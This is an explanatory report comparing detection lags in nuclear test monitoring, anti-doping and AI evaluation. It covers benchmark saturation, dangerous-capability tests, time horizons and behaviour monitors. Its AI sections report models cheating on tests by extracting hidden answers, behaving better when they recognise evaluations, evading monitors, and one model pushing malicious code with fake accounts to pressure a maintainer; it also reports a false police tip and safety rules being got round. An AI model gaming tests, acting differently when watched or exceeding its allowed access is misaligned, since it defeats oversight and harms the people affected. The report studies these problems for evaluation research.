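On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and of muffling it in a cavity. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a second official cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the site. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

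Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, after the Americans had given an exact time, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the threshold, and the organisation could not determine their cause from these data.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a signal at that time. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar, particularly when only one station has a good recording, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

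By the rule of thumb above, which is less reliable for very small explosions, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT in solid rock. Liang cites estimates that a cavity can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock and up to 70 in salt. The same signal could therefore come from a muffled explosion of 100 to 200 tonnes in rock, or from an earthquake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), American officials have since put the alleged yield at 10 tonnes, which would suggest that the cavity muffled the explosion very little.

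Muffling a larger test is difficult. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that muffling a one-kiloton explosion requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Radioactive gas could still leak through cracks and reveal the test.

Kitov also reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020. Kitov's software compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 earlier events, whereas the usual software looks for a sudden rise in signal strength. Comparing waveforms can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. It found 30 possible events in the region over the three days, while the official catalogue had one. Most occurred at similar times of day, which suggests mining, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. The method finds only events close to a known one, and it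 gives analysts many more small events to explain.

The dispute now extends to the treaty itself. In October 2026 the American official Christopher Yeaw argued at the United Nations that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban on explosions of every size. The CTBTO's own threshold supports the narrower point that distant sensors cannot enforce a limit of zero. Floyd's answer is to bring the treaty into force so that inspectors can investigate small events, but the United States is among the countries whose ratification is still needed.

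On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, together with radioactive tracers, to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that scientists will use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. If China did carry out the test it is accused of, these reference data came more than six years after it.

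## AI evaluation: benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests and behaviour monitors

Some AI evaluations, like the American air-sampling flights of 1949, were running before the capability they were built to detect appeared. Others came into use only after companies had sold the AI systems for a year or more. The lag depends largely on what the instrument measures. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models, often predate the capability they measure but soon stop being useful. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could give serious help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack, and they began at about the same time as the models they cover. Behaviour monitors, like those used against malware, track what a model does while people are using it, and they lag the most.

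### Benchmarks that came before the capability

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved. The benchmark was therefore in place before the capability, but after 14 months it had almost no room left to measure further progress. The revision means the two scores do not come from exactly the same problems, but this can hardly explain so large a rise.

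Epoch AI already has a harder test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website that collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Because the list is fixed, the results show how often models fail, which announcements of single successes do not. But Adamczewski and Bloom concede that the test cannot determine how much of a solution was already in the mathematical literature.

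A benchmark can also lose its value before any model reaches the top score. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults reported in open-source software and runs automatic tests on each repair. OpenAI helped to build it and published it in August 2024. Only 18 months later, in February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. The benchmark therefore had problems with both specificity, because memorised answers produce false positives, and sensitivity, because faulty tests produce false negatives.

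Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and calls the benchmark saturated. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% for the same model, leaving more than a third of the possible points unearned, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize used its own standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and stores the model's notes between steps. It also used a partly private set of puzzles, so the harness may not be the only difference.

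### How to tell that a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so alike, near the top, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the "so alike" part into a number and calculated it for 60 text-based benchmarks. They compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

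SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone could produce. R compares the observed gap with SE. If the gap is small relative to SE, R is close to 0 and the saturation index S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, which they call the effective sample, instead of n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't appear unsaturated merely because of their size.

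Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 400 questions. The effective sample is 20, the standard error is about 0.075 and R is about 0.27. S is then 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. The table repeats the calculation with all 400 questions as the sample, then applies the usual method to the FrontierMath Erdős results.

| Scores compared | Effective sample | R | S | Class |
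|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 95% and 93%, 400 questions | 20 | 0.27 | 0.93 | Very high |
| The same, using all 400 | 400 | 1.19 | 0.24 | Low |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2 of 68 and 0 of 68 | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | High |

The same two scores can count as very high or low saturation, depending on a choice about the sample. When Akhtar and colleagues switched this choice for all their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation class, although the ranking hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one of them saturated.

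The last row shows that the formula also gives a high value to a new test that models almost always fail, because five scores near zero are as close together as five scores near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn that such a test may become useful again when models improve. Readers therefore have to check the scores as well as the index.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the standard error in the formula, which raises R.

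Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help. Developers can still learn what kind of question a test contains and train their models for it. The evidence is thin, however, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts did somewhat better than others of a similar age.

A valid test may saturate because the best models have mastered the task, so saturation is not always a failure. It is a minor inconvenience for someone choosing between models, but more serious if the test was meant to show that a model could not do something dangerous.

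### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Because researchers cannot let someone attempt a biological attack to see whether a model could help, they test the model on easier tasks that an attacker would also have to master. If the model fails these tasks, it probably could not help with an attack either. If it passes, it may be dangerous or it may only be good at the easier tasks, and researchers cannot tell which from the test. Such tests therefore provide less reassurance as models become more capable.

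Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside experts examined whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. The non-profit Alignment Research Center also tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers without human help, and found it ineffective at these tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run evaluations since November 2023, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

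The detection lag for these tests was about zero or slightly negative, counted from public release. But developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a test shortly before release can still come after the first real use.

Early results were reassuring. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial in which 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly better answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

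In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such a weapon. OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proof of the danger.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without definite evidence that it could carry out a whole attack. The same month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its published report on the model's testing) that the model had saturated the company's cybersecurity tests and most of its automated tests of AI research ability. To decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could.

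| Danger | Early test | When results stopped settling the matter | Interval |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Help with biological weapons | March 2023, GPT-4 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 26 months |
| Cyberattack | March 2023, GPT-4 | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 35 months |
| Autonomous work | March 2023, GPT-4 | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (automated tests only) | 35 months |

The intervals are rough because developers replaced individual tests several times and set their own thresholds. The survey also shows how staff judgement can take the place of a test that is no longer useful. Sixteen people who work with a model every day may give a better picture of it than any benchmark, but they are employed by the company that wants to release it, and another laboratory cannot repeat their judgement.

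In AISI's tests, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by a trade association, adds that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond that of people with doctorates. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but doesn't show the upper limit of that ability.

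### Time horizons and their limits

The team that had tested GPT-4 later became METR, an independent non-profit organisation. METR avoids a fixed top score by measuring how long a task a model can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers time skilled people on a range of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve, which can be written as

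P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour tasks.

In January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cited a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year.

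METR has to keep rebuilding its time-horizon test to keep up with AI models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains that an earlier update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

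Part of the difficulty is the reference standard, the time a person takes to complete a task. Timing several people is much harder on a task that takes weeks than on one that takes ten minutes. METR has to estimate the time for some tasks that no person in its trials completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The length of the horizons was less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

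An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor corresponds to about four months of progress. METR could therefore be right about the speed of progress and still estimate that a model crosses a particular threshold about four months too early or too late.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the data fit fairly well with the usual assumption that difficulty grows steadily with each doubling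 of human time.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model often exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task as intended. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same basic harness. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do when it tries to solve the task properly, while counting it as success includes tasks that the model never solved.

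METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post, because the company had shared confidential information. In return, METR got access to the model's raw reasoning, which few outsiders see. The arrangement resembles Roche's cooperation with WADA on CERA, except that METR was judging OpenAI's own product and OpenAI had a say in what METR published.

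### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The gap can arise simply because benchmark tasks are usually short and tidy, with an answer that a computer can check, whereas an office task may involve missing information, several colleagues and a result that only an experienced person can judge.

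Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In that case, the benchmarks made the models look more useful than they were. Tests can also underestimate a model if users give it better tools than the testers had or think of a use that nobody tested.

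*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved acceptably less often in the tests than in real use. A company that relied on these tests would therefore think its agents worse than they are, the reverse of what happened with Volkswagen's diesels, which ran cleaner in tests than on the road.

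A wrong guess about the purpose of the test may explain this. The gaps were largest for models that most often stated a mistaken purpose in their reasoning. In an experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. For example, an agent that thinks it is in a hacking contest may treat a security warning as part of the puzzle. The study covers one company's models and one kind of situation, so the direction of the gap could differ elsewhere.

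### Models that recognise a test

AI models' ability to recognise tests has quickly become common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gave the latest British results. In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives this figure.

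AISI's 96% figure can be read as the model's sensitivity in detecting tests, but its specificity is missing because the figure does not cover how often the model suspects a test during real work. If the model suspected a test just as often there, the suspicion could not help it behave well only when someone was checking. If it rarely did so, good test results would be weak evidence about real use. The model may also raise the possibility of a test without acting on it.

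Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much the idea of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the test transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator could connect the idea to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

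A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did find that the model broke a rule less often when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

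This appears to conflict with OpenAI's finding that mentioning an evaluation changes little. However, the added line also revealed the test's purpose by telling the model that the benchmark was about behaviour. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But they are enough to show that a low rate of cheating in an announced test need not hold elsewhere.

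Good results are harder to interpret once models recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Both agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than any other model they compared in a set of tests.

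### Monitoring what models do in use

The set of tests in that dispute came from a real incident. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing for hacking ability had taken unauthorised actions against people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI knew of no actual harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. AISI published its first report on 4 August, at most five weeks after it discovered the actions.

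The evaluation was designed to measure the model's capabilities, but the more alarming result concerned its behaviour. A capability test does not automatically stop or even report bad behaviour that occurs during the test, so a behaviour monitor is also needed.

Another case took longer to come to light. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, since it was marked as spam. Anthropic had built the model and was running it, so it was better placed than any outside monitor to notice. A record of the web forms the model had filled in would presumably have been enough to detect the tip. The delay therefore looks more like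 a failure to check than the lack of a method, though the two months also include the time it took to tell the police.

Developers now typically monitor an AI agent with another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. Companies began selling agents that operate a computer in late 2024 and early 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitoring was common by December 2026. The detection lag, measured from the first sales of these agents to the first routine use of any such monitor, was at most about two years.

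That figure is probably too generous, because it counts a monitor as present even if it misses the behaviour in question. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. For behaviour that no current monitor can detect, the lag is censored, meaning that only its length so far is known.

Detection methods may also be getting weaker. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how AI systems could become harder to check before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening in new models, some faster than expected. AISI's tests also indicate that recent models can evade some monitors more often than earlier models could, although the institute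 still considers monitoring useful. Like benchmarks, monitors may lose value as models improve, but a new monitor is harder to validate than a new benchmark because nobody has a full record of the misbehaviour it should have found.

### Whether AI is unusually well measured

One can object that this holds AI to a standard few technologies have met. Outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its public release, whereas steroids had been used at the Olympics for at least 16 years before the first test for them. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in the developers' reports they reviewed. AISI tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers can also give testers an exact copy of the product, while anti-doping testers have had to wait for someone to send them a used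 syringe.

Some of these measurements are informative. METR's doubling time holds up under fairly large changes to the analysis. AISI measures protections as well as abilities, and the time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but notes that the experts could still get past the protections of every system they tested.

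*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, but argues that they cannot measure how much better one model is than another. A rise from 60% to 70% might mean a small practical gain or an entirely new ability. The time horizon was meant to solve this problem by using hours of human work as the unit, but Fithian's results suggest that even those hours are not equal steps in capability.

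The objection holds for capabilities that are easy to score, such as mathematics and programming, where instruments have often been ready before the models, but it is much weaker for behaviour. Even a large number of benchmarks gives poor coverage if most of them test similar skills under artificial conditions, and a developer's access to its own model did not prevent a two-month delay over a single web form. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. If other developers did the same and published the results, outsiders could check how well pre-release tests had predicted the model's later behaviour.

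## What predicts the length of the lag

The detection lags in the six histories and in AI range from about minus five months to more than 40 years. Seven conditions might explain the differences. In a comparison of 15 cases, the lag tended to be shortest where someone had paid for monitoring before serious harm appeared. It also tended to be shorter where an existing instrument could detect the new target. Neither condition guaranteed a short lag, and 15 well-known cases are too few to prove that any condition matters.

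### Fifteen cases side by side

The last seven columns of the table answer these questions:

- Looks natural: Does the target closely resemble something natural or harmless?
- Maker helped: Did the maker give monitors a sample, a method or access by the time use began?
- Test required: Did the law require a test before sale?
- Tool existed: Could an instrument already in use detect the target with little or no change?
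- Target adapts: Do the people or systems being monitored change their behaviour to avoid detection?
- Paid early: Did someone fund monitoring before serious harm appeared?
- Foreseen: Did someone recognise the danger before real use began?

| Capability | First use | Method | Routine use | Lag (years) | Looks natural | Maker helped | Test required | Tool existed | Target adapts | Paid early | Foreseen |
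|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead arsenate on fruit | 1890s | 1836 | Late 1920s | About 35 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PCBs | 1929 | 1966 | After 1966 | 37+ | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Soviet bomb tests in the air | 1949 | 1948 | 1949 | −0.4 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anabolic steroids | 1954–60 | 1974 | 1976 | 16–22 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
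| Soviet underground tests | 1961 | 1960s | About 1971 | About 10 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glyphosate on food | 1974 | 1970s | 2016–18 | 42–44 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transfusion of own blood | By 1984 | None | None | 40+ | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| PC viruses | 1986 | Late 1980s | Late 1980s | 1–3 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EPO | 1988 | 1995–2000 | 2000–03 | 12–15 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
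| Credit default swaps | 1990s | 2006 | 2006 | About 10 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| THG | 1999 | 2003 | 2003 | About 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Darbepoetin | 2001 | 2000 | 2001–02 | About 0 | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| CERA | 2007 | 2007–08 | 2008–09 | 1–1.5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volkswagen diesels (US) | 2008 | Before 2008 | 2015 | 6–7 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
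| AI agents | 2024–25 | By 2026 | By 2026 | Up to 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Darbepoetin, a modified form of EPO, went on sale in 2001. Its question marks mean that little is known about the preparations for it. Some of the other answers are debatable. Seismographs, for example, existed long before 1961, but the entry is "no" because they could not reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes.

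The next table compares the median lags of the "yes" and "no" cases. It uses the midpoint of each range and the known limit of each open-ended lag.

| Condition | Median if yes (cases) | Median if no (cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looks natural | 12 years (4) | 7 years (11) |
| Maker helped | 2 years (3) | 10 years (11) |
| Test required | 25 years (2) | 10 years (13) |
| Tool existed | 4 years (4) | 10 years (11) |
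| Target adapts | 5 years (10) | 35 years (5) |
| Paid early | 2 years (5) | 19 years (9) |
| Foreseen | 4 years (8) | 16 years (6) |

Early payment for detection looks like the best predictor of a short lag. If it made no difference, the probability of a contrast at least this strong would be about 3.5% under a standard rank test. But if seven independent predictors were all useless, there would still be a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. The result also depends on single labels. If darbepoetin is counted as a case where nobody paid early for detection, the probability rises to about 9%. Whoever assigns the labels also already knows how each case turned out, which can bias the borderline ones.

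### Resemblance and adaptation

Tests are hard to develop when the target resembles its surroundings. Recombinant EPO and an athlete's own stored blood are both hard to distinguish from what the body already contains. Researchers needed years to find a method for detecting recombinant EPO, and they still have no direct test for stored blood. But glyphosate does not occur naturally in soybeans, and its lag was still among the longest in the table. Resemblance seems to lengthen the method lag, while the deployment lag depends on other factors. This may explain why the two medians, 12 and 7 years, are fairly close.

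More surprisingly, targets that adapt had much shorter lags. Three of the five targets that do not adapt are chemicals on food or in the environment, which caused no visible emergency. A virus that wipes a disk or a rival who suddenly rides faster creates pressure to act. The lags are probably shorter because adaptation often occurs where someone has a strong reason to look, not because adaptation itself shortens them.

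The table also counts only the time to the first instrument in routine use. After that, an opponent who adapts can start a new lag. Saugy and Leuenberger (2020), in *Anti-doping*, give an example from skiing and cycling, whose federations set limits for red blood cells in the 1990s. By 1998, all the major professional cycling teams had decided to buy the same type of blood analyser the officials used, so they could check their riders first. There were also rumours that athletes were diluting their blood with hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid hospitals use to replace lost blood volume.

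The IOC put HES on its list of banned substances in January 2000, and a laboratory in Cologne published a urine test for it. Six Finnish skiers tested positive for HES at the 2001 world skiing championships in Finland. If the rumours were right, the lag for HES was about three years. That lag is not counted in the lag for EPO, although the skiers were probably using HES to hide EPO.

People being monitored can also resist openly, but in cycling this caused only a short delay. In May 1996 researchers began taking blood from riders at a Swiss race to find out how common EPO was. The riders' association stopped them because nobody had asked the riders for consent, and the researchers had to destroy the samples. A month later, with the association's agreement, they collected 80 samples at another race. The main obstacle was that none of the blood values they measured could prove that a rider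 had taken EPO.

### EPO against CERA

CERA and the original EPO are the most similar pair in the table. Both drugs raise red blood cell counts, athletes in the same sports misused them, and laboratories had to find them in the same body fluids. The lag was 12 to 15 years for EPO and at most about 18 months for CERA. The makers of EPO are not known to have helped anti-doping laboratories, whereas Roche worked with WADA for three years before CERA went on sale.

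Roche's help was substantial. BikeRadar's *Tour update* quotes the company as saying it provided samples of the drug and reagents for tests. The article also corrects a claim by WADA's president that Roche had put a marker in the drug to make it detectable. Both Roche and WADA said the company had added nothing to the drug.

In *How to detect blood doping* (2009), Lamon, Giraud and colleagues examined a blood test. Roche supplied all the materials, reagents and antibodies for it, and two of the authors worked for a Roche company. The researchers gave six healthy men one injection each and followed them for up to 27 days. With a cut-off of 100 picograms per millilitre, the test had a sensitivity of 80% over four weeks. None of 140 drug-free samples exceeded 37 picograms per millilitre, so the specificity in this study was 100%. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to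 about 2%, but the wide margin below the cut-off suggests a much lower one.

However, the two cases differ in more than the maker's help. CERA came second, when laboratories already had a urine test for EPO that could recognise it. CERA also stays detectable for longer. Lamon and colleagues could still detect a single injection after 8 days in every man and after 27 days in some. WADA did not exist when athletes began to misuse EPO in the late 1980s, so a willing manufacturer would have had no such agency to work with.

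Darbepoetin helps to separate these explanations. According to German Sport University Cologne's *Darbepoeitin (NESP)*, suspicions of misuse arose in November 2001, and three athletes were caught at the Winter Olympics the following February. Laboratories already had a test, although Keeping Track's *DARBEPOETIN (ARANSEP)* describes press reports that, until the last day of those Games, had put one 18 months to three years away. When a Russian skier appealed, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) found that the EPO test could detect darbepoetin "without modification".

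The lag was shorter for darbepoetin than for CERA. Darbepoetin has two more sugar chains than EPO, which moved its bands well away from those of the natural hormone, so the existing EPO test could detect it immediately. The comparison is imperfect because it is unclear whether Amgen, which makes darbepoetin, gave any help. Still, the existing test probably explains more of the difference in lag between EPO and CERA than Roche's help does.

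Roche's advance sample may have saved WADA a few months, or perhaps a year. Laboratories had to test blood to confirm most of the cases from the 2008 Tour, but the older method would have worked even then, since it gave clear results when the French laboratory used it on the riders' blood. The sample let laboratories establish that the older method worked before they had a suspect.

Other cases also give mixed evidence on whether help from the maker shortens the lag. The lag for THG ended as soon as a laboratory received a sample, though the sample came from a used syringe, not the maker. Glyphosate's manufacturer had to supply a method, but FDA still took more than 40 years to test food for the herbicide. A sample or method from the maker can remove the method lag, but a laboratory or agency still has to use it.

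### Instruments that already exist

The darbepoetin and CERA cases suggest that adapting an instrument is much faster than inventing one. The advantage is greatest when the instrument measures an effect that many targets share, as the athlete biological passport does. According to *Serum Proteomic Changes after Randomized Prolonged Erythropoietin Treatment and/or Endurance Training*, the passport's blood values respond even to gene doping. But the passport is less specific, because altitude or illness can change the same values.

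An existing instrument seems to shorten the lag mainly when it is already examining the right samples. In the lead arsenate and Volkswagen diesel cases, the instruments existed, but nobody applied them to the new target. Chemists could detect arsenic decades before farmers sprayed it on apples, and regulators already required portable exhaust meters for trucks. In the doping cases, laboratories were already testing athletes' samples every week, so a new drug passed through the instrument without anyone having to decide to look for it.

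### Laws, money and foresight

A legal duty to test before sale had disappointing results in both cases where it applied. Monsanto provided a method for glyphosate, but it did not fit into FDA's routine screening. Volkswagen's cars had to pass an emissions test, but their software could recognise the test. These cases show that a law can require a test that monitors won't use or that can't detect the problem. Two cases are too few to show that such laws lengthen lags, and without the law there might have been no method for glyphosate at all.

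Money spent before the harm appeared had better results. It paid for the American flights that detected the first Soviet bomb and for work on detecting CERA before athletes could buy it. Underground nuclear tests are the main exception. The United States spent heavily on seismology but still took about ten years to develop the ability to identify explosions of a few kilotons, because the physical problem was hard.

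Governments and companies may also fund an instrument early partly because they expect it to work, and instruments with good prospects tend to arrive sooner anyway. The 1949 network is some evidence against this explanation, since Oppenheimer's panel had grave doubts that it would work.

Foresight helped much less without money. The four cases with both had a median lag of under two years. In four others (PC viruses, lead arsenate, glyphosate and the diesels), someone had recognised the danger but nobody paid for monitoring in time, and the median lag was about 21 years. Of these, only the viruses had a short lag, because customers began paying for scanners once their disks were infected.

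Even where both were present, funding came late. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in *We've Been Here Before* that scientists in at least five countries had recognised the possibility of a nuclear weapon before September 1939. The United States ordered a detection network eight years later. It used less than two of the ten years it had to prepare, and the network was ready only months before it was needed.

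### Three theories of why control comes late

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the best-known general account of such delays in 1922. In his theory of cultural lag, material conditions such as machines usually change first. The laws, customs and institutions that people use to deal with them, which he called adaptive culture, change later, so for a time they no longer fit the new conditions.

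Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. He estimated that by sometime between 1850 and 1870, machinery had made accidents common enough in the United States to justify workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without requiring them to sue. Most states had no satisfactory system until about 1915, so the lag was about half a century. About 30 years of it was deployment lag, because Germany had introduced a working system in 1884.

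He offered several reasons for such delays. The people who need a change may not be those who must pay for it, and an old rule may still serve some other purpose. Both reasons fit glyphosate, where shoppers had an interest in testing but FDA had to find the money, and the existing methods still worked well for other pesticides. The theory also fits lead arsenate, credit default swaps and the diesels.

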